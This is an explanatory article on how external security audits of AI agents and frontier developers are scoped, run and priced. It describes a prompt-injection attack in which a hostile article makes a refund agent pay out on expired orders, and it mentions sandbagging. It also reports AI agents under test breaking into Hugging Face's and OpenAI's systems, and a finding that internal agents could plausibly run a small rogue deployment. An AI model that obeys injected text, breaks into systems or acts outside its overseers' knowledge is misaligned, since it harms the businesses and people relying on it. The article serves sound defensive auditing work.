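# External security audits of AI systems: cost, depth and the role of automation

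## What is an external security audit of an AI system?

An external security audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, and often of the firm behind it, by people independent of the firm who report what they find. The report lets outsiders, such as customers or regulators, rely on a claim about security without testing it themselves.

Customers often ask for external audits. Intercom sells customer-service software that includes Fin, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use other software to act as well as answer. A business that puts such an agent in front of its own customers cannot easily inspect the risk that a stranger might talk it into handing over somebody else's records. In December 2025, Intercom announced that it had earned AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, and offered it to customers as "independent validation" that its AI systems are safe (Intercom,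 2025). Certified firms undergo third-party audits and quarterly simulated attacks across more than a thousand risk scenarios. According to the security specialist Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an accredited audit firm collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC, the startup that owns the certification, runs the technical tests.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a claim, within a stated scope, using stated criteria. For Fin, the claim is that the agent resists manipulation, and the criteria are the fifty or so controls in AIUC-1. Evidence includes test results, logs, documentation and development records. The scope is the easiest part for readers to overlook. Intercom's announcement names Fin but gives no model version or list of tools. Zeltser advises buyers to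 ask for both, since the vendor chooses which agent to put forward.

### Five kinds of assessment

People use "audit" for at least five kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls all of these "assessments" and reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination that assures others that a firm's statements are accurate or that the firm meets a standard. Buyers and sellers of audits use the word more loosely.

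In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a defined system within a fixed time. The glossary entry *penetration testing* from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that testers mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The client gets a list of weaknesses, with proof that each is real. If the list is empty, the client knows only that these testers did not get in during the time they had.

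Red teaming is a looser term. In ordinary security, NIST's entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attack on an organisation's missions and business processes, which could include its staff and buildings as well as its computers. For AI, NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in single models and neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people misleadingly use the term for all AI testing when it is one phase of it. A buyer therefore learns little from hearing that a product was red-teamed unless the vendor also says who attacked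 what, and for how long.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, gives the example of testing whether a model falls below a danger threshold for autonomous AI research. Outsiders may check the developer's evaluations, run their own, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. Lending expertise is closer to contract research than to auditing, because the outsider is not judging a claim. Even a faultless evaluation leaves most security questions open. For example, a model's score for hacking skill does not indicate who could steal the model.

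Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 covers a firm's AI management system, which means the policies and processes by which it governs its AI work. ISO (2023), the international standards body, describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certified firm has shown an outside body that it has a process for finding and treating risks, but certification does not require anyone to have tested its chatbot by attacking it. ISO (2025) later published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates.

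SOC 2, the security assessment American software buyers know best, results in an attestation report rather than a certificate. In the report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Pierce (2026), an auditor who performs these examinations, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that companies usually seek a report after receiving a customer's security questionnaire that ends with "please provide your SOC 2". A Type I report covers whether the company designed its controls suitably as of one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period.

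An audit's stated scope limits what its opinion covers, as METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) illustrates. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people that evaluates AI models and sometimes handles confidential information about unreleased ones, so its partners have reason to care about its security. The audit firm Insight Assurance examined the design of METR's controls on its evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025 and signed its opinion that December. The opinion excludes Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, and does not address how well METR evaluates models.

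None of the five replaces another, so sellers obtain more than one. Intercom, for example, lists SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and several others alongside its AIUC-1 certificate.

### What can be attacked or fail

An AI system includes more than a model. Stephen Ajayi, an engineer at the security firm Hacken, wants the scope of every engagement to separate the system's layers, because a safeguard in one layer may not protect the next. The list below draws mainly on Ajayi's *AI Red Teaming Methodology*, which Hacken updated in October 2026, and adds the weights from Brundage and colleagues.

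- The model. An attacker can talk it out of its safety rules, which is known as a jailbreak, or can plant malicious examples in its training data so that it misbehaves later.
- The application around the model, including its standing instructions, its filters and the code that receives its answers. If that code passes the model's text straight to a database or a browser, hostile text can turn into a command.
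- Data sources and tools. The agent may read a document that an attacker has doctored, or hold permission to do far more than its job needs.
- The supply chain: models, datasets, plugins and software packages from other firms, any of which somebody may have tampered with upstream.
- The hosting, with its cloud accounts, login systems and interfaces. Ordinary flaws here often make an AI-specific attack matter.
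- The model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's filters.

Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. They also warn that a firm can guard its public interface well while leaving its weights or training machines exposed, in which case an audit of the interface alone would give a false picture of the firm's security. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually has no weights to lose, but it inherits any flaws in the supplier's model.

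A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work through many steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

### What AI adds to ordinary security auditing

All the usual work on servers, passwords and code remains necessary. AI adds three difficulties.

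An AI system's outputs vary between runs, so the same hostile message may fail nineteen times and succeed on the twentieth. A finding is therefore a success rate rather than a yes or no. Ajayi tells testers to record the number of runs and the success rate, to compare each attack with a harmless baseline, and not to treat one surprising answer as a reproducible flaw. Testers can also miss a real flaw if they do too few runs. Assuming that tries are independent, a tester who tries an attack with a 1% success rate 20 times has about an 82% chance of missing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 tries.

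A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page as one stream, whereas conventional software can usually keep commands separate from the data it processes. The model cannot reliably tell which parts of the stream to follow. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. Security teams hesitate to approve agents largely because, as the audit firm Sensiba puts it, they "hold credentials and act on instructions from untrusted inputs". An auditor therefore cannot count an instruction to the model, such as "never reveal customer data", as access control. If the model reports that it has deleted a file, the auditor has to check whether the file is gone.

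Finally, an AI system may keep changing after it is audited. A new model version can alter behaviour across the whole product. Even when the model stays the same, changes to prompts, filters, tools or data sources can make the running system differ from the one the auditor saw, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. They think a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Ordinary audits also go out of date (the METR opinion includes a warning about this), but seldom this fast.

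### How much the auditor sees

The terms for how much access an auditor gets come from penetration testing. According to IEEE's *Penetration Testing*, a black-box tester knows only the identity of the target, a white-box tester gets full documentation and source code, and a grey-box tester gets something in between, such as an ordinary user's account.

For AI models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes levels of access by how much of the model's internals an auditor can see. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals, including the weights and intermediate computations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* adds "outside-the-box"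 access to code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results, which can matter as much as access to the internals.

Definitions of these labels vary. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box material, while *Expanding External Access* includes it under black-box access. In Ajayi's methodology, white-box access covers the client's source code, prompts, tool settings and data flows, with no mention of weights. A "white-box audit" of a chatbot might therefore cover all the code the seller wrote but not the internals of the model it rents. A list of what the auditor saw is more useful to readers than the label.

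According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) still describes AI firms as reluctant to grant access to their models. This hampers security work because, as *Expanding External Access* notes, black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

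### How sure the auditor is

Accountants have long graded how much confidence a report should give. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, bases its grades on the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information under review is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level, then states a direct opinion, such as "the controls were suitably designed". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. This is a weaker conclusion than a direct opinion, and a hurried reader can easily miss the difference.

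An audit can give high confidence about a narrow scope. Insight Assurance's report on METR gave reasonable assurance, but only about the design of controls on one date, and it left out the hosting company. A penetration test that lists vulnerabilities without a conclusion against stated criteria can be useful, but it does not count as assurance, because the IAASB excludes consulting from the term. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose their own four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, and place reasonable assurance at the second step.

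### Two markets

Auditing the few frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, is a very different business from auditing the many firms that sell products built on those models.

Audits in the frontier market examine, among other things, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether a hostile state could steal its weights. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely, and that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities. The terms of these audits are set in individual, confidential contracts. New AI safety laws also apply specifically to frontier developers, and each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers.

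The market for product audits is older and more crowded than the market for model audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends AIUC-1 to firms whose customers or procurement teams press them to demonstrate control over their AI. A seller can collect quotes for a SOC 2 report, but a frontier developer can hardly do the same for a bioweapons evaluation. Competition also has a drawback: Zeltser observes that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Brundage and colleagues hold that a product audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

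In both markets, expert time is scarce and costly, while software is cheap and can repeat a thousand probes after every update. Experts and software also find different flaws. Software can catch a failure that occurs once in several hundred tries, which few people would have the patience to look for. Skilled testers chain together small weaknesses that look harmless on a checklist. Ajayi treats a scanner's output as only a candidate finding until a person confirms that the flaw is reachable, repeatable and serious enough to worry about.

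## How is an audit carried out, from scope to report?

An audit begins with an agreement on what to examine. The auditor then reads documents, interviews staff and attacks the system, and the developer fixes the flaws the auditor finds. The audit ends with a report on the findings and how long the conclusions stay valid.

Suppose a small software firm sells a customer-service agent to online shops. The agent answers shoppers' questions from a knowledge base of help articles, looks up their orders, and can refund up to $200 on an order less than 30 days old. A member of staff handles larger refunds. A big retailer wants to buy the agent but asks for an external audit first. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* uses a similar case to illustrate what evidence an assessor should gather. The company sent the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors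 the financial system.

### Scope

The developer gives the auditor architecture diagrams, the model and prompt versions, a list of the agent's tools and permissions, and the names of outside suppliers. Ajayi also asks which actions must always pass a fixed check in code or get a person's approval. For the refund agent, one rule is that orders older than 30 days are never refunded. Having that rule in writing helps a tester later tell a security failure from a merely odd answer.

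AIUC recommends recording an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and limits approved for the system. In the example, the scope covers the agent, the knowledge base, the process that adds articles to it, and the refund service, an ordinary program that sends money when the agent requests it. The scope excludes the payment processor and the internals of the rented model. A developer who wanted a milder report could try to exclude the refund service too. Testers could then show that the agent requests improper refunds, but not that the service pays them.

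### Threat model

A threat model describes who might attack the system, how they could reach it, and which outcomes are unacceptable. In Ajayi's method, the auditor starts with what is worth protecting, ranks attack scenarios by likelihood and impact, and turns them into a test plan. The plan sets the number of repetitions and the pass and fail thresholds.

The refund agent controls access to the shop's money and its customers' records. A dishonest shopper could attack it through the chat window, and anyone who can get text into the knowledge base could attack it through that text. The parties might tolerate an off-topic answer in one conversation in a hundred but no wrongful refunds. They need to agree on these limits before testing, because a developer who has seen the results has an incentive to argue that the observed failure rate is acceptable.

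Threat models mostly fail by leaving out possible attacks. Public lists of common AI risks help auditors plan, but no general list covers how a particular firm fills its knowledge base. A team that considers only attacks typed in by a hostile shopper won't test the articles in that knowledge base.

### Access agreement

Before testing begins, the parties sign rules of engagement. Ajayi's version specifies limits on query rates and cost, the test accounts and data that testers may use, emergency contacts, conditions for stopping, and who cleans up afterwards. Testers need explicit written permission to test a live system, involve real users or attack a supplier's service. They may not send the client's data to an outside testing tool unless the agreement allows it.

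For the refund agent, the developer sets up a copy of the system with fictitious shoppers and orders, and connects it to a dummy payment account so that a successful attack loses no real money. The developer also gives the testers logs of every article the agent retrieves and every refund it requests. Without those logs, a tester who saw a wrongful refund could not tell whether a hostile article, a badly written prompt or an ordinary bug had caused it.

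A test copy can also differ from the live system. If the engineers leave out a nightly import of articles to save effort, they may unintentionally exclude the weakest entry point from the audit. The auditor should compare the two configurations and record the differences.

### Documents and interviews

Auditors next check the developer's claims about its practices against its settings and records. In its guidelines for auditing model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check contracts on dataset use, examine whether technical safeguards are in place, and review existing reports such as SOC 2. Sensiba says an AIUC-1 audit requires an accredited auditor to review production code, configuration and logs.

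Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 involves two audits. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the first usually lasts one or two days and consists of document review and meetings with the people responsible for the AI management system. The second, typically four to twelve weeks later, tests whether the system works in practice. If more than six months pass between them, the auditor may have to repeat the first.

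In the refund example, the developer's policy states the 30-day rule clearly. The auditor reads the code and finds that the refund service enforces the $200 limit but never checks the age of the order. The 30-day rule exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. A support worker then mentions in an interview that a script copies in product articles from suppliers' websites every night without anyone reading them first. The testers use these two findings to decide where to look.

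An auditor who took the policy as proof would have passed the refund control. AIUC wants evidence both that a control is well designed and that it works in the deployed system. For refunds, that means tool settings, transaction limits and records of actual tool calls. Interviewing only managers has a similar weakness to relying on the policy, because they tend to describe the process as they designed it.

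### Technical testing

The testers list every route into and out of the system, record its configuration, and then attack it. For the refund agent the main types of attack and their consequences are:

- Hostile messages from a shopper, which could bring an improper refund or expose the agent's hidden instructions.
- Hostile text in an article that the agent retrieves, which could change how it treats shoppers who have done nothing unusual.
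- Weak separation between client shops, which could show one shop's customer records to another.
- Excessive use, which could run up the developer's bill for the rented model or make the agent unavailable.
- Ordinary flaws in logins or interfaces, which could let an attacker call the refund service without going through the agent at all.

Automated probes sent through the chat window find nothing serious. One tester instead follows up on the interview by placing an article containing hostile text in the test copy's supplier feed. Posing as a shopper, she then asks an ordinary question that leads the agent to retrieve the article. The agent answers the question and also refunds a 90-day-old order. The dummy account shows that the payment went through.

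She saves the article, the conversation, the refund request, the payment record and the versions of every component. She does not rely on the agent's account of why it acted. AIUC warns that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps that produced its action, and prefers records of inputs, retrieved content, tool calls, permissions and approvals. AIUC-1's optional logging control still includes reasoning traces where available, which can suggest what to investigate but don't prove why the agent acted.

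Testing can also go wrong if a supplier updates the rented model partway through, because results from before and after the update then come from different systems.

### Confirming and rating a finding

At this point the wrongful refund is only a candidate in Ajayi's scheme. A second tester repeats the attack 60 times and gets nine wrongful refunds, a rate of 15%. Another 60 runs with a harmless version of the same article produce none. The comparison links the refunds to the hostile text, but with only 60 runs of the attack, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%.

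The auditor then classifies the finding. Under Ajayi's rules, getting a model to break its own policy counts as a security vulnerability only if it crosses an agreed boundary or leads to concrete harm. If a shopper talks an agent into writing a rude poem, the auditor would record that as an observation about quality. An agent that pays out money against the 30-day rule, however, has crossed a boundary that the developer put in writing.

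Rating severity takes more judgement. Ajayi's scale has five levels (critical, high, medium, low and informational), and the rating depends on the harm shown, what the attacker needs beforehand, how reliably the attack works, how far it reaches, and whether anyone can notice and reverse the damage. The developer argues for medium because an attacker has to get text onto a supplier's website, the attack usually fails, and each refund is capped at $200. The auditor rates it high because the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, a 15% success rate means a payout about once in every seven tries, and the agent is authorised to move money without human review.

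The same article might also reach every shop that imports from that supplier, which could justify a critical rating. The testers did not test this, so the auditor reports the wider attack as plausible but untested and leaves the rating at high.

Auditors can inflate a report by counting every strange answer as a vulnerability, and clients can press for lower ratings. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. In the refund case, the developer may point out that the auditor misread a log, but may not negotiate a "high" rating down to "medium" because a customer is waiting for the report.

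### Repair and retest

The developer chooses and makes the repair, and the auditor checks it. The engineers first try the quickest fix, an instruction telling the model to ignore any commands in articles. The original attack now fails in all 60 runs. But that result is compatible with a true success rate of almost 5%, and a real attacker would try other wordings. The tester rewords the hostile text and gets three more refunds.

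An instruction to the model does not enforce access control, so the engineers change the refund service to check the order's age and owner in ordinary code before issuing a refund. The invented results below show the difference this makes.

| System and article tested | Runs | Improper refunds requested | Improper refunds paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original system, harmless article | 60 | 0 | 0 |
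| Original system, hostile article | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| New instruction, same hostile article | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New instruction, reworded hostile article | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| New instruction and code check, both hostile articles | 120 | 4 | 0 |

The attack still occasionally works on the model, but the refund service rejects the request. The tester tries to bypass the new check, for example with another shopper's order. They also confirm that legitimate refunds still go through, because a repair that blocked every refund would pass the attack test but break the product.

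Whether the finding is now closed depends on how the auditor worded it. Ajayi marks a finding "resolved" once an independent test shows that the repair withstands the original attack and relevant variations, and "mitigated" if the underlying condition remains but other controls limit it. By this standard, "An attacker can obtain refunds on expired orders" is resolved, but "Text in articles can steer the agent" is only mitigated. The second finding should have its own entry because the agent's next tool may have no check like the one on refunds.

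Skipping the retest is a common failure at this stage. Ajayi's methodology lists it as optional, so a client can stop after announcing a fix. The finding should then read "remediation claimed", and a buyer should treat the fix as unproven.

### The report

The auditor presents the results to engineers and executives and delivers a report with a summary, technical evidence for each finding, and the status of the fixes. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards and executives would get the full report, and outsiders would get a shortened or redacted version.

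For the refund agent, the report should give the exact versions tested, list the payment processor as out of scope, describe the expired-order finding as high severity and resolved, and record the article problem as unresolved. It should also list the changes that call for a new assessment. AIUC's list includes a new model, altered prompts, extra tools, higher transaction limits and a different customer population. Usually the auditor need only repeat the tests that a change affects, provided somebody can show that the rest of the system stayed the same.

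The retailer, not the auditor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It needs the full report to make that decision, because a badge or one-page summary from the sales team would leave out the open finding and the missing payment processor.

### How AIUC-1 organises the work

AIUC-1 turns most of these stages into a standard procedure for AI agents. The version of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. For each one, AIUC lists what a developer "should" do and what it "may" do. Some entire requirements are optional, including the one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

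Under the requirement on unsafe tool calls, a developer should restrict the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log its calls, but human approval for sensitive operations is optional. An agent could therefore earn the certificate while issuing refunds that no person approves, so a buyer who expects human approval has to check the report for it.

Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, risks the customer defines, invented facts and tool calls. The tool-call test is closest to the refund example because it involves attempts to take unauthorised actions and access restricted data.

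AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the assessment material and then issues the certificate. The outside auditor has a narrower role. BSI, the British standards body, offers only the audit of operational controls in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Accounts of the early stages of an AIUC-1 audit differ. In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says that AIUC staff look for gaps, help the client close them and then test the agent. Schellman then makes its independent assessment. In Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor's own staff collect and review evidence with the client before testing starts. In both accounts, AIUC tests the product and also grants the certificate, a conflict of interest that readers of the report have to weigh.

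Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page on the website of Fin, Intercom's certified agent, reports that AIUC gives four to eight weeks on its certification page and five to ten in its answers to common questions. A firm that already has good records and safeguards will finish sooner, because much of the time is spent finding and closing gaps.

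The certificate lasts twelve months, according to Fin, as long as the technical tests continue at least quarterly. AIUC's submission also refers to recurring tests and an annual reassessment. Between tests, much depends on how the developer handles changes. AIUC-1 requires it to define which changes need formal approval, such as a new model or a material change to the prompt, and to name a person responsible for each. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two valid certificates can be based on different versions.

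### Auditing a frontier developer

The refund agent's auditor can limit the audit to one product, but Brundage and colleagues argue that the auditor of a frontier developer has to examine the whole organisation, because risk arises from its digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

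This changes every stage of the audit. Scoping starts from the company's activities and includes models that only its staff use. Auditors may get access to training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. A few auditors might read some of this material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Interviews matter more, because no attack on a chatbot can show whether managers overrule their safety staff. For the technical work, the Frontier Model Forum describes assessors replicating a developer's own tests, reviewing its methods, or applying independent methods.

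Auditing would continue after the first report. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance and safety culture), extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This is mostly a plan for the future, because they place the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

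Their main reason for the wide scope is to avoid what they call an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part or a simplified version of it. This error can happen in four ways.

Portfolio blindness means examining one of a company's systems and overlooking the others. An auditor might spend months on a developer's flagship chatbot while an older model with weaker filters stays available to paying programmers and a more capable unreleased model writes code inside the company. The auditor could be right about the chatbot and still learn little about the company's risk. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can lead to harm even if it is never released to the public.

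Configuration drift can come from a single small change. Suppose an auditor tests a model together with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Two weeks later, engineers loosen the filter because it also blocks medical students' questions. The audit's conclusion no longer holds, even though the model has not changed. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a statement of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

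Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. The refund agent was a small example. The model answered questions well, and the refund service correctly paid requests from an agent it recognised, but together they paid out on expired orders. At a frontier developer, a coding agent may behave well in its evaluations and a training cluster may have sound login controls, but if an engineer lets the agent work under her own account, it may be able to alter the training of the next model. Separate reviews of the agent and the cluster would not have covered that risk.

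A company can secure its product well but protect its model weights poorly. Its chatbot might withstand months of expert attack while dozens of employees and contractors can copy the weights to an outside computer. An auditor has to examine staff permissions, storage and the movement of data to find this weakness, because a test of the chatbot doesn't cover them.

Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may each cover only part of this, as long as a company's audits together examine every major area. Two excellent reports on the same chatbot still leave the model's weights unchecked, so somebody has to compare the audits' scopes.

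## How deep can an audit go, and what does each depth cost?

An audit's depth is how much the auditor relies on their own evidence instead of the developer's word. In a shallow audit, a small team tests one system for a few weeks and accepts most of what the developer says about everything else. In the deepest kind, which so far exists only as a proposal, several teams would monitor the developer continuously on the assumption that it might be lying. Brundage and colleagues divide this range into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and expect the price to rise from a few hundred thousand dollars for the first level to several million a year for the top two.

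### The four assurance levels

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers a single system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, can switch its safety filters on and off, and gets a little confidential information about the company's decisions on that system. The auditor also runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red teaming, reads documents the company supplies, and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. This can reveal dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. It will miss abilities that take skill to elicit and won't show whether staff do what the documents describe.

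An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, also covers the company's practices. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, unredacted safety documents and interviews across several departments. The auditor can rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check whether it ran them as described. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use. The audit can detect carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore, but only in the areas the auditor sampled.

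At AAL-3, high assurance, everything the company does is in scope unless otherwise agreed. The auditor has white-box access to all models, can examine any process or interview any relevant person, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Software monitors the models and the use of computing power continuously for years. An audit at this level should catch most concealment, but it could still fail if someone tampered with the monitoring or if several parties colluded.

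AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, destructively test samples of the hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think that the United States and China might one day need something like this to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed.

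Suppose a developer trains a model and hides it from auditors. At AAL-1 the auditor trusts the developer's list of models. At AAL-2 the auditor sees records of computing use but assumes nobody has falsified them. At AAL-3 the auditor tracks computing power independently enough to notice a large unexplained run, and at AAL-4 the auditor should notice a fairly small one even if the developer is actively hiding it.

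| Level | Duration | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Achievable, with early pilots done | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment | Several million dollars a year |

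Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the dates in the table are hopes that depend on research nobody had yet done. They give the same price for AAL-3 and AAL-4, which can hardly be right because AAL-4 adds extra audit teams, site inspections and hardware testing to everything in AAL-3.

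### The arithmetic of a product audit

The cost of an audit to the firm that undergoes it has four parts:

Cost = (auditor days × day rate) + (probes × cost per probe) + (developer staff days × daily staff cost) + retests

The refund agent is again the example, and the figures are illustrative. The auditor spends 30 days at $2,000 a day, for $60,000. Software sends 8,000 probes at $0.05 each, for $400. The developer's staff spend 15 days at $800 a day preparing documents, setting up the test copy and answering questions, for $12,000. The total before retests is $72,400, of which the probes make up about half of one per cent. A retest that takes three auditor days, two staff days and a full rerun of the probes adds $8,000.

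Netguru's *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* describes how the software consultancy attacked its own AI sales agent with Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts and has a language model grade the answers. One set of tests sent 7,980 probes in an hour and forty minutes for about $400. A cut-down version of that set sent 1,615 probes for about $80, and the largest set sent 24,780 for about $1,239. Netguru calculated these costs by assuming that each probe uses 5,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) at $10 per million tokens, or five cents per probe. An agent that takes many steps to answer each message would use more tokens and cost more per probe.

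Automated testing costs little compared with the labour in an audit. The 8,000 probes cost as much as a fifth of one auditor's day. Reliably catching a failure that occurs once in a hundred tries takes about 300 tries, which cost $15 at five cents each. An auditor who repeats each attack only a few times therefore saves very little money. Netguru calls automated testing expensive, and that might be true for a small team that reruns every test after each update.

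But more probes create more work for people. Suppose the judge model flags 2% of the 8,000 probes as failures and an auditor needs 15 minutes to check each one. Those 160 cases take 40 hours, or five auditor days, and cost $10,000, which is 25 times the price of the probes. Netguru warns that a model grading another model sometimes makes mistakes, so skipping these checks would put false alarms in the report.

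The same formula helps a buyer understand quotes for the standard assessments. The price of a penetration test mostly reflects auditor days. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 need few or no probes, but they take up the client's staff time. A SOC 2 Type II report, which covers a whole period, takes more auditor days than a Type I. AIUC-1's technical tests recur every quarter, so a buyer should compare its annual cost with that of the other assessments. Four runs of 8,000 probes would come to $1,600 a year, plus the time of whoever investigates the results.

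An auditor's quote doesn't include the client's own labour. Schellman estimates four to eight weeks for AIUC-1. If that kept one employee busy full-time at $800 a day, the client would spend $16,000 to $32,000 on top of the fees. Two quotes for the same certificate can cover different amounts of work, so a client can compare them better by asking how many auditor days each price includes.

### Testing the frontier estimates

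Brundage and colleagues give their figures as totals without a breakdown and attach "very high uncertainty" to them. The formula offers a rough check. At $2,000 a day, $300,000 to $600,000 would pay for 150 to 300 auditor days if the money went on nothing else. Five people could work for six to twelve weeks on that budget, which fits the stated length of an AAL-1 audit. A million dollars would pay for ten people for ten weeks. The estimates are therefore reasonable as long as labour remains the main cost.

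In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents had behaved. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR (2026) estimated that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no payment.

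At the price in the product example, $400,000 would buy eight million probes. That sum excludes the investigators' pay, yet it already falls within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Even so, the investigation was narrow and did not cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or OpenAI's internal investigation and planned repairs. According to *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post by the security writer Ottenheimer (2026), the first two site visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and the investigators received the full set only on the third visit.

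One case can't establish a typical price, and an incident involving many agents over several days may need unusually heavy analysis. The credits are also valued at what a customer would pay, which is probably more than they cost OpenAI to supply. Still, the case shows that computing can cost more than on-site labour. Ottenheimer reports that METR has advertised a cyberforensics job at $402,048 to $578,583 a year, which is about $1,800 to $2,600 a day in salary alone over 220 working days. Even if all three investigators were on site all six days, their time there would have cost less than $50,000 at those rates, not counting their analysis and writing elsewhere.

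A broader assessment came closer to AAL-2. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information such as how the companies used those models internally. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. An auditor who saw only the public products could not have reached either conclusion.

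The cost of that work is less clear. The previous autumn, METR (2025) told donors that each of its three main workstreams, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. If all the risk assessment money had gone to assessing these four companies, it would have been $1.25 million each, close to the estimate for AAL-2. But the $5 million was a fundraising target, and the workstream may have included other projects.

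The nearest comparison for AAL-3 is an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the company gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redaction of certain sensitive findings. Six people on the salaries in METR's cyberforensics advert would earn $2.4 million to $3.5 million a year. "Several million dollars a year" is therefore a plausible price for a permanent team at one developer, but salaries could use up most of it, and AAL-3 also calls for continuous monitoring, many subcontractors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports.

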